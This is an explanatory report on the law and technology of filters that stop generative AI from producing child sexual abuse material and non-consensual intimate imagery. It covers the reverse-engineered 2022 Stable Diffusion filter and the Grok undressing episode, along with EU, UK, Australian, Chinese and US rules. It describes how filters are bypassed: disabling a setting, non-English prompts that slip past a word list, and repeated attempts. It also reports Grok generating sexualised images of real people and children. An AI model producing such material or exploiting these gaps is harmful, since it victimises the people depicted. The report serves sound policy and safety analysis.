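# Safeguards against illegal output from generative AI, and what providers must disclose about their content filters

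## What a content filter is and why its coverage matters

Generative AI systems turn a request, usually a written prompt, into new text, pictures, sound or video. A content filter is the part of the system that checks the request or the result and blocks, changes or flags anything that appears to belong to a prohibited category. Companies use filters to keep their systems from producing illegal material, such as sexual images of children. They also use other safeguards, from cleaning the training data to closing accounts. Users can tell that a filter exists when some requests are refused, but they can seldom tell which kinds of content the company built it to catch or how often it fails.

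### The Stable Diffusion filter of 2022

Researchers understand one early filter unusually well because anyone could read its code. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described a "Safety Classifier included by default" that would remove pictures the user might not want and whose settings anyone could adjust. The announcement did not list what the classifier looked for.

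Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how the filter operated. (Red-teaming is authorised testing that tries to make a system fail so that its makers can repair it.) When a user entered a prompt, the model first produced a picture. The software then ran the picture through CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and phrases into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and places a picture close to the words that describe it. The software compared the picture's embedding with 17 stored embeddings, each representing a sensitive concept, using cosine similarity, a number that approaches 1 as two embeddings point in the same direction. Each concept had its own threshold, and if the picture's similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold, the user received a black rectangle instead of the picture.

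*Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) reproduces the code that makes this decision. The filter blocked a picture if s − t + a was above zero for any of 17 concepts, where s is the picture's similarity to the concept, t is the concept's threshold and a is an adjustment that is normally zero. A separate list held three "special care" concepts, all depictions of children. Closeness to one of these did not block a picture by itself, but it raised a to 0.01, which made the main test slightly stricter.

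The developers documented none of this. They published the 17 embeddings without the words behind them, so Rando and colleagues had to reconstruct the list. Every concept on it concerned nudity or sex. The filter did not cover violence or gore, including violence against children, because the special care list only tightened a test for sexual content. A plain copy of the list turned out to be in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation behind the training data, but nothing there connected it to Stable Diffusion, and it named five special care concepts where the released filter used three.

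According to Rando and colleagues, the missing documentation kept application developers from judging the risk and from adding a stronger filter where they needed one. They did not count how many developers this affected, but the point is hard to dispute. A team that built a picture app for children and turned on a filter called a "safety checker" would have had to test it to learn that it allowed a picture of a killing.

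The filter is no longer current. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that the next major version removed nude images, over some users' objections. The case is still useful because it separates two easily confused questions: which safeguards a company must have, and what it must tell people about them. Stability AI had a safeguard but explained almost nothing about it. Another company could do the reverse and openly describe a filter that hardly works.

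The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in July 2026. Since 2 December 2026, one of its provisions has banned companies from marketing systems without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if those systems foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent. The wording of the ban does not require companies to publish what their safeguards cover.

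### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A model is the trained core of an AI product, a very large file of numbers used to compute an output from an input. A system is the working product around it. Under the AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI agents, even a user interface counts as a component of the system.

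The 2022 filter was part of a system, not part of the model itself. People who ran Stable Diffusion through the software library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, got the filter, but the model that enthusiasts could download and run on their own hardware came without one, as Boykis pointed out. Any claim about a filter therefore needs to specify the product, since "Stable Diffusion has a safety filter" was true of only one of the two products with that name.

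The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that builds a photo editor on somebody else's model and sells it under its own brand is a provider, which the Act calls a "downstream provider". An advertising agency that uses the photo editor is a deployer, but its individual designers are not, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Somebody who makes fake pictures at home for amusement is neither, although other laws, including criminal law, may still apply.

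The company that built a filter can inspect and test it at will, while the photo-editor company and the advertising agency depend largely on what that company tells them.

### Illegal content and content that breaks a company's rules

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and other intermediaries, defines illegal content as any information that fails to comply with EU law or with a member state's law, whatever its subject (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The Act leaves it to other laws to determine what is illegal, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *illegal content*. The same picture can be legal in one country and illegal in another. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, called the definition broad and rather vague and objected that it does not settle which country's law a company should apply.

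Companies also forbid a lot of content that is legal. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, gave the example of Midjourney, an image generator that for a time rejected prompts containing terms for the human reproductive system, such as "cervix". The Stable Diffusion filter looked for nudity and sex, much of which is lawful between adults in most countries, and its code did not test whether a picture broke a law. A company can therefore truthfully report that it blocked a million prohibited requests when hardly any of those requests were for anything illegal.

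Much of the recent law concerns two categories of illegal material. One is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means sexual depictions of children. The amended AI Act treats wholly or partly synthetic CSAM the same way as photographs. United States federal law, as published by GovInfo, also defines child pornography to include computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a minor in sexually explicit conduct.

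The amended AI Act defines non-consensual intimate material as realistic imagery, audio or similar material that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, and is made without their freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent. The definition excludes cartoonish depictions, nudes in which no one is identifiable, and partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts.

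A picture does not show whether the person in it consented, so a filter like the one from 2022, which measured only how close a picture came to a concept such as nudity, could not have distinguished unlawful intimate material from lawful material.

### Filters, classifiers and their two kinds of error

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines "content identification technology" as technology that analyses content to assess whether it is of a particular kind, such as illegal content. It gives keyword matching, image matching and image classification as examples. The Act counts these tools as "proactive technology" when a company uses them without waiting for someone to report a particular item. This wider term also covers tools for profiling users and for spotting patterns in their behaviour.

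Midjourney's list of banned words is an example of keyword matching. Image matching, in its most common form, compares a compact fingerprint of a file with those of known illegal files. It therefore finds copies but is of little use against newly generated pictures. For those, a company needs a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a given category.

A classifier becomes a filter when somebody chooses the score at which the system will act and what the action will be. In Stable Diffusion, the similarity scores served as the classifier's output, the thresholds turned each score into a yes or a no, and the action was to show a black rectangle. The same classifier can be used in a strict filter or a lenient one, so its name is little guide to how a product behaves.

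A false negative is a prohibited item that a filter lets through, and a false positive is a permitted item that it blocks or flags. Blocking lawful requests or outputs is called over-blocking. When Boykis was making an illustration for a blog post, for example, the filter blanked a harmless picture of dolphins. Rando and colleagues requested a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit 15 times, and the filter blacked out 8 of the results. It blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The sample was small and the team did not claim to be exhaustive, but the difference was large, and it came from an association inside CLIP that no developer had chosen.

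Reducing the harmful images a filter misses tends to increase the harmless ones it blocks, and vice versa. According to a comment in the Stable Diffusion filter's code, developers could raise the adjustment to get a stronger filter, "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images". How many false positives are acceptable depends on the use. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023), a study of ways to make image generators produce less inappropriate material, rejected the filter for research because of its high false positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users and hiding potentially inappropriate images from them.

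A filter's coverage means both the kinds of content, languages and media it was built to catch and the share of each that it does catch. The 2022 filter checked only pictures, not prompts, and looked only for sexual content. By design, it caught no gore. It caught some sexual content, but its developers did not publish the share. A single overall catch rate can hide this unevenness. A filter that stops 95% of sexual pictures and no violent ones will score very well or very badly depending on the mix of pictures in the test.

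### Labelling AI-generated content is a different duty

Article 50 of the AI Act sets duties that officials also call transparency, but these concern the marking and labelling of AI output, not filters. Providers of generative systems must mark outputs in a machine-readable way, such as with a watermark, so that software can recognise them as artificial. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, which are generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label some AI-written text on matters of public interest. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. The new bans on CSAM and non-consensual intimate material also took effect on 2 December, so the two sets of rules are easy to confuse.

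Labelling is meant to help people recognise what AI has made or altered, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). A label therefore describes an output that has already left the system, while disclosure about a filter concerns outputs the system should have stopped. An illegal picture is still illegal with a watermark, and a company could mark every output perfectly without anybody learning what its filter misses.

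In 2023, Gahntz, then a policy researcher at Mozilla, asked whether AI companies should report how often and why they rejected users' prompts, much as social media companies already published regular reports on the material they took down.

### Who wants to know what a filter misses

Stable Diffusion's developers gave two reasons for hiding their filter's list of concepts. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed stating in the model's public description that the concepts were hidden "to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". A content warning would protect readers from explicit content nearly as well as hiding the list, but the security argument applies to any filter whose weak points are worth finding.

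In the discussion below natolambert's text, a commenter asked whether the developers could at least give broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity. The commenter wrote that some people would want to be sure that certain things never appeared, and others would want to know whether the filter was hiding too much. Those are ordinary reasons to ask, and developers and regulators have others. A developer can fill a gap with another filter only if they know where the gap is, and a regulator cannot judge whether safeguards are adequate without knowing where they fail. The sentence "this filter does not check for violence" would have helped all of these people, but it would have been just as helpful to someone looking for a system that produces violent pictures of children.

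## What the law requires providers to prevent

Companies that offer generative AI in the European Union have no general duty to stop their systems from producing illegal material. The European Parliament proposed such a duty in 2023, but the final AI Act left it out. The bans that began to apply on 2 December 2026 cover only child sexual abuse material and intimate material depicting real people without their consent. The scope of the law is different in each of Britain, Australia, China and the United States.

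### The general duty proposed in 2023

The Parliament's negotiating position on the AI Act, adopted on 14 June 2023, covered foundation models in Article 28b. The final Act calls these general-purpose AI models. Paragraph 4(b) would have required companies that provided such models for generative AI to train them, and where applicable design and develop them, with "adequate safeguards against the generation of content in breach of Union law". The safeguards would have had to match the generally acknowledged state of the art and respect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

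This broad duty would have covered anything that EU law forbids, from terrorist propaganda to breaches of copyright. But it was narrower than the Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content, because it left out material that breaks only a member state's own law, as most defamation does. The Parliament did not say how often a model could fail before its safeguards would count as inadequate.

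The EU's AI Act, adopted a year later, contains no equivalent. Its Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds a duty to assess and reduce "systemic risk", but only for the most capable models. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities and effects that can spread at scale (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The developer of a very large model might have to treat the mass production of abuse images as such a risk. A company did not break the AI Act by releasing an ordinary image generator without a filter in 2025.

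### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is also available inside his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person with a short instruction and get an altered version back. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that people used it to undress children and place them in sexualised positions, and that some images showed children being physically harmed.

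Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group estimated that figure by scaling up from a random sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had posted. This gave about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, some 23,000 of them appearing to show children. The New York Times, using its own method, estimated 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women over nine days. "Sexualised" is a wider term than the legal definitions, so neither estimate is a count of illegal images. But totals this large could not have come from a few skilled users who had found an obscure trick.

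X first put the responsibility on users. In early January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers. In mid-January, it announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that it would block such pictures altogether in countries where they were illegal. The announcement gave no figures for how often the new measures failed.

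Vergnolle attributes the episode to weak safeguards. She cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. She compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. Some of her other evidence is weaker, because the claims that xAI trained Grok on abuse material and lacked "industry-standard guardrails" come from people who are suing or accusing the company.

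Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and was still publishing updates on it in mid-October (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act later in January, and the outcome was still pending when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

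The Commission's case depends on the duty of very large online platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the systemic risks that arise from their services. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. If she is right, X already had this duty and avoided it by deciding for itself what its reports would cover.

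Both investigations are possible because X is a platform where people share content. Either law would be much harder to apply to a website that only digitally undressed people in uploaded photographs and returned the images privately.

### What the EU banned in 2026

The EU dealt with such websites in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and added two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) concerns non-consensual intimate material, and point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material.

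Under point (ba), the material must depict the person realistically, but the setting can be unrealistic. A nude of a politician standing on the moon counts if the body and face are believable. Changing the background of an existing intimate picture or improving its contrast does not count, as long as the change exposes nothing more and does not alter the sexual activity shown. For point (bb), the regulation uses the definition in a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which covers visual depictions and live performances but not written stories.

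The exception for partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts matters for the Grok case because many of the requests were for pictures of women in bikinis. The new ban would probably not cover a tool that produced only bikini pictures of adults, however humiliating, although national law might still apply.

The regulation does not prohibit every system that could produce the banned material. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations.

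Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, including in its advertising and sales material. If a company advertises an app for generating nude images of classmates, that is therefore the app's intended purpose, even if the terms of use forbid it. An app for making intimate pictures of consenting adults can be lawful, but its provider should have a reliable way to collect consent from the person depicted and to demonstrate it later.

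**The material is a foreseeable result and the safeguards are inadequate.** In this case, the provider intends the system for something else, such as general photo editing. The rule then applies only if the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the banned material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company may therefore build a model that can draw naked bodies if its safeguards are good enough.

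The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Now that people have used Grok to undress others in photos, it would be difficult for the provider of a photo editor to argue that nobody could have expected the same misuse. The Act does not define "reproducible". On an ordinary reading, the word excludes a one-off result that no one can obtain again. It is less clear whether it covers an output that appears once in every thousand attempts.

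The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers have to comply with the bans before the guidelines are final.

### When safeguards count as adequate

Recital 12 of the regulation is the best available guide to what "reasonable and adequate" means. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law. They do not bind anyone by themselves, but courts and authorities read the articles in their light, as the website that publishes *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. Recital 12 names these measures as examples:

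- data cleaning, which removes harmful material before training
- refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests
- safe prompt design and output controls
- runtime prompt guardrails, which check requests while the system is in use
- content classification and filtering mechanisms
- usage restrictions
- abuse detection mechanisms, for instance to find accounts that keep trying
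- notice and action mechanisms, through which people report material and the company responds.

Under the recital, safeguards "could include" these measures, so a provider does not need all eight, and having all eight would not be enough on its own. Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. To be adequate, they must align with state-of-the-art measures and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output in each specific case. When judging adequacy, providers must take account of known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification.

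A provider can meet one part of the requirement without meeting the other. If the best filters on the market still let through a large share of disguised requests, a company that bought one of them would be in line with the state of the art but could not show that it had sufficiently reduced the risk. Under the recital's wording, it would have to take a further step, perhaps removing the photo-upload function.

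The recital also sets a weaker standard than the article it explains. Article 5 requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output, which sounds close to a guarantee, while the recital requires only a sufficient reduction in likelihood. The weaker standard is the more plausible reading. No filter that works by scoring content catches everything, so the article read literally would prohibit almost every capable image generator, and the recital expressly says that the ban should not stop providers from developing such capabilities. Neither text gives a figure, so a company that has measured its failure rate at 1% cannot tell from the regulation whether that is low enough.

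"Demonstrably" may be the recital's hardest requirement to meet, because a provider that has never tested its filter will find it hard to show that the filter works, even if it does.

After release, providers must also use their safeguards to correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them, including circumvention. Where a company keeps control of its system, for example by running it through a website, the recital suggests that it could track and report methods of misuse, within the limits of privacy law. A filter that was once adequate may stop being adequate if a way around it spreads on a forum and the company does nothing.

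In Recital 14, the legislators defend the bans as justified interferences with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business because they are limited to realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent. A duty to prevent all illegal output, like the one the Parliament wanted in 2023, would have been much harder to defend on those grounds. Whether a sentence is defamatory or a speech incites hatred often depends on facts and context that a filter does not have, so a company facing a heavy fine would be tempted to block anything doubtful.

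### Deployers, fines and enforcement

The rule for deployers, the organisations and professionals who use a system, prohibits them only from using it in order to generate or manipulate the banned material. An advertising agency may make ordinary advertisements with a badly protected image generator, and it is not liable if the generator produces an intimate picture by accident.

*AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explanation by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines that take reports of abuse material, says the rules also prohibit intentionally using AI to generate such material. This is correct for deployers, but most people who typed requests to Grok were presumably private users, whom the Act does not count as deployers. For them, the relevant law is criminal law. In June 2026, the Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed on tougher criminal rules that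 address AI-generated abuse material and the systems designed to produce it. INHOPE notes that these rules still need formal adoption.

Fines for breaking the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two, so a group with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up that runs an undressing app and has a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000. Since such apps can be small businesses, many of their owners risk fines of less than €35 million, although authorities have other powers and the same conduct may also be a crime.

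The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for enforcing the rules on most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The Commission is also responsible for AI systems embedded in very large online platforms. National authorities are responsible for most other systems. Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

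For an AI system inside a very large platform, recital 32 makes the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act "the first point of entry". By Vergnolle's account, an authority that started from X's assessments for those three years would have found no mention of Grok, the system that caused the trouble. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but officials who obtain information under one of the two laws may use it under the other only if the company agrees.

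Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only firmer enforcement of its existing rules. Her case that existing law was enough is strong for Grok inside X but weaker for the rest of the market. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, point out that the Digital Services Act's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small sites that are often based abroad. The new ban applies to providers of any size, including foreign ones that place systems on the EU market, but collecting a fine from an anonymous operator overseas would be hard. The Commission seems to have this in mind, because on the day the ban began it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps from spreading through their services.

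### Two imaginary products

Suppose a company called Larkspur runs a website where people upload holiday photographs and describe the changes they want. It blocks a list of English words and checks every finished picture with a nudity classifier. Before launch, its testers try to generate intimate pictures of consenting adult volunteers. (National law decides whether Larkspur may run similar tests for child sexual abuse material.) They succeed in 2 of 500 attempts in English and 60 of 500 in Polish. The word list doesn't work in Polish, so the testers can ask for poses and camera angles that the classifier handles badly.

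Larkspur's intended purpose is harmless, so the question is whether the banned material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. It is foreseeable because the product edits clothing in photographs of real people. It is also clearly reproducible with Polish prompts. Each attempt has a 12% chance of producing the material, so if attempts are independent, a user who tries ten times has a 72% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.88¹⁰). Larkspur could hardly call these safeguards adequate given its own test results.

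The English result is harder to judge. At a success rate of 0.4% per attempt, someone who tries ten times has about a 4% chance of getting past the filter, which Larkspur might call a sufficient reduction, but someone who tries 200 times has a 55% chance. The company would therefore do well to add a safeguard against repeated attempts, such as suspending accounts after several blocked requests. This is presumably why recital 12 lists usage restrictions and abuse detection alongside filters. Even with these safeguards, it is uncertain where an authority would set the limit.

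Six months later, a user reports a phrase that gets past the classifier. Larkspur controls the website, so it can block the phrase the same day, look for accounts that have used it and retrain the classifier. If it ignores the report, it risks breaking the ban, no matter how good its safeguards were at launch.

Suppose a research group called Juniper publishes an open-weight image generator, which anyone can download and run. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but under Article 2(12) this exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 5. Juniper therefore cannot rely on its licence to avoid that article. It can clean its training data and train the model to refuse, and downloaded copies will keep the effects of both measures. But it has no user accounts to suspend, and it cannot withdraw copies that people have already saved.

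Much depends on the phrase "without significant technical modification". If Juniper ships a filter that a user can switch off by changing one setting, that change is unlikely to count as significant, and an authority could treat the system as if it had no filter. The filter in Stable Diffusion's 2022 public release was similarly easy to disable, though it was on by default. If a user has to retrain the model on thousands of intimate pictures, Juniper has a better argument that the result is no longer its responsibility. The regulation does not settle the many real cases between these two, such as when a user adds a small file that somebody else has trained and shared online.

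Recital 12 makes some allowance for Juniper. Corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system in question, including its "release and distribution strategy", and the recital mentions open-source releases as an example. Juniper could publish a repaired version and a warning, and perhaps no authority would ask for more. Awkwardly, if two companies offered the same image generator, the one that gave up control of it would have to do less to correct it afterwards. An authority could limit this advantage by expecting more of Juniper before release, since the company will have few options later.

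Article 5 also might not cover a model published on its own, because it prohibits AI systems, and a model without an interface or other components may not be a system. If Juniper published only the model and another company built an app on it, that company would be the app's provider and would have to ensure that the app's safeguards were adequate. Shultz and colleagues, writing shortly before the bans took effect, recommended that the rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models and the "gateway" sites that direct visitors to undressing tools.

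### The United Kingdom and standalone chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act places its main duties on search engines and on services where users can encounter what other users share. Services that publish pornography have separate duties to keep children out. A chatbot can come under the Act if it lets people share what they make or searches several websites. A chatbot is largely outside the Act if it talks to one person at a time, does not search the web and does not produce pornography.

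The Grok investigation exposed this gap. Ofcom could examine X, where the pictures appeared in public posts, but said in early 2026 that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because of how the Act treats chatbots. Ofcom's power to investigate could therefore depend on where a user typed a request, even if the request and the model were the same.

Parliament responded in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations extending the online safety rules to illegal AI-generated content. This power does not itself create a duty or an offence, and until ministers use it, it does not require the provider of a standalone chatbot to install or improve any safeguard.

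In October 2026 the Home Office issued police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on new criminal offences that cover undressing tools. As the title indicates, the offences concern people who make or supply such generators. They most resemble the part of the EU ban that deals with systems meant for the purpose. A general-purpose image generator with a poor filter would be hard to describe as a "purported intimate image generator", so these offences do not obviously fill the gap that the Grok case revealed.

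Requirements are getting stricter for services covered by the Online Safety Act. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These measures deal with images already on a platform, while the EU ban concerns whether the generator should have produced them.

### Australia

Australia regulates generative AI services directly, through an industry standard for "designated internet services", a broad category that includes many websites and apps. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, made the standard, which has applied since December 2024. It includes a class called "high impact generative AI", which roughly means services that someone could use to generate the most serious kinds of material, such as child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism.

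Providers of these services must take steps to prevent such output, review and test their models for the risk, and adjust them when testing finds a weakness. The Australian standard applies even if users cannot share anything with one another, so it could cover a standalone image generator that the gap in British law leaves out. The standard also covers platforms that distribute models for others to download, which the EU's Article 5 does not mention.

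Australia's rules also differ from the EU bans in subject matter, since they cover pro-terror material and the EU bans do not. Like the EU, Australia sets no percentage that a provider's safeguards must reach.

### China's numerical thresholds

China has gone furthest towards a general duty to prevent illegal output. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, forbid generating any content that laws and regulations prohibit. The ban covers obscenity and violence, as well as incitement to subvert state power and other political speech that is lawful in most democracies. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by training the model further), and report to the authorities.

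Services offered to the public that can influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes what a company should be able to show. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but companies use it to prepare their assessments.

Unlike the European rules, the standard sets numerical requirements. A provider needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords for blocking and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It also needs at least 500 questions the system should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. In sample tests, the system must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

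China's limit on wrongful refusals is unusual. The EU bans and the Australian standard specify what providers must prevent, but neither limits how much lawful material a filter may block. A Chinese provider cannot pass by refusing everything, at least on the questions in the bank.

The numbers are less exact than they appear. With a sample of 300 prohibited questions, a system can get 15 wrong and still reach 95%. The percentage is the same whether those 15 are mild insults or instructions for abusing a child. The provider also assembles much of the test, so the result depends on how hard its questions are. Larkspur would have passed easily in English but failed in Polish, and a provider that tested only in English would have missed the failure.

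Fixed thresholds give companies and officials something definite to check, and small companies can plan for them. The European test can keep up with improvements in technology without a new law, and it can require more of a system that edits photographs of real people than of one that draws cartoons. But in the meantime, companies have to guess what it requires of them.

### The United States

Federal law in the United States mostly imposes duties on companies once they know about illegal material. An online provider that becomes aware of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The same statute explicitly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such material.

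The reason is partly constitutional. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable government searches, and police generally need a warrant to look through private messages or files. A company that chooses to search its own service is a private party, so the amendment does not apply to it. If Congress ordered companies to search, courts could treat them as government agents. Defendants could then argue that every warrantless search was unlawful and that judges should exclude the evidence, which might help some offenders escape conviction.

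This argument is about searching what belongs to users. It applies less clearly to a company checking pictures its own model has produced, and not at all to cleaning training data. A federal duty to build safer generators would face a different objection under the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography because they also covered images that were neither obscene nor made with real children. Congress could probably still require safeguards against clearly illegal material, but it has not done so for image generators in general.

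The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues write that the UK now has a 48-hour rule too, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

The same researchers give reasons to doubt that removal is enough. They searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted or mentioned 50 members in connection with such material, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The count includes members whose names appeared only in leftover search results or on pages that advertised undressing tools. For eight members, all women, the researchers found manipulated sexual imagery that was online at the time. A removal rule would have helped those eight only after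 each had found the imagery and reported it.

In the EU, searching for child sexual abuse material is also partly voluntary. According to INHOPE, a temporary law allows online services to choose to detect and report this material until 3 April 2028, while negotiations continue on a permanent law that would set out what services must do.

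## The layers of protection, from training data to account bans

Large AI companies rarely depend on a single filter. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague on a beach to Larkspur, the imaginary photo-editing website, and asks for a version without the swimsuit. If Larkspur had a large provider's safeguards, its developers would have removed illegal pictures from the training data and trained the model to decline such requests. The system would check the photograph and the wording of the request. If the model still produced a picture, another filter would check it before the user received it. Larkspur would also record blocked requests for each account, so it could suspend people who kept trying.

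Each layer uses different information. A request filter checks the user's words before there is any output to examine. An output filter checks the finished picture but may not have access to the words that led to it. The people who clean the training data do so without knowing what users will later request.

### Cleaning the training data

Developers train image generators on large collections of pictures, mostly copied from the web, and some of those pictures are illegal. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion links to pictures with captions, parts of which Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION had filtered the list before releasing it, but *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) still found many hundreds of known child sexual abuse images. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations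 had confirmed 1,008.

According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford researchers thought that even such a small share of images probably affected what the generators could produce, and that using the images compounded the abuse of real victims, some of whom appeared repeatedly.

Thiel relied mainly on hash matching, which compares the fingerprints, or hashes, of files. An exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, is one of the two main kinds and depends on every bit of the file. Two different files almost never have the same exact hash by accident, but if someone saves a photograph at a slightly lower quality, the new file has a completely different hash and the match fails.

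A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. In a simple version, the software shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square that is lighter than average and a 0 for the rest. A resized copy might differ from the original in 3 of the 64 digits, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about half of them. The developer chooses a limit, say 8 digits, and two pictures that differ by no more than that count as the same. A looser limit catches more of the heavily edited copies but also more innocent pictures. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which Thiel used, does a more elaborate calculation for the same purpose. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that perceptual matching can find a known picture even after someone has resized or compressed it.

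Neither kind of hash can recognise newly generated material, because a new picture is not on any list and is usually not a close copy of one that is. Once an analyst has listed the picture, hashing can find later copies. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) offers companies a list of AI-generated abuse material for this purpose.

LAION withdrew its dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and further hashes from Thiel. It had computed exact hashes of the original pictures in 2023, so its staff could find the matches without opening a link. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had both a very high score from a classifier for unsafe images and suspicious words in the text.

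LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected abuse material in the original dataset, partly because many of the links were probably dead. That bound is reasonable for files that exactly match the hash lists, but doubtful for all the illegal pictures in the dataset, because exact matching misses altered copies and hash lists don't cover unknown pictures. Thiel also used perceptual hashes, classifiers and a search for pictures similar to known ones, and found more suspected items, although some may have been innocent.

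Companies still scan training data in much the same way. Amazon (2026) told a US senator that it had flagged 1,098,047 possible abuse images in public web data during 2025. It removed them before training its models and reported them to NCMEC. Staff later reviewed the reports, confirmed 4,376 items, and found that the other 99.6% were false positives.

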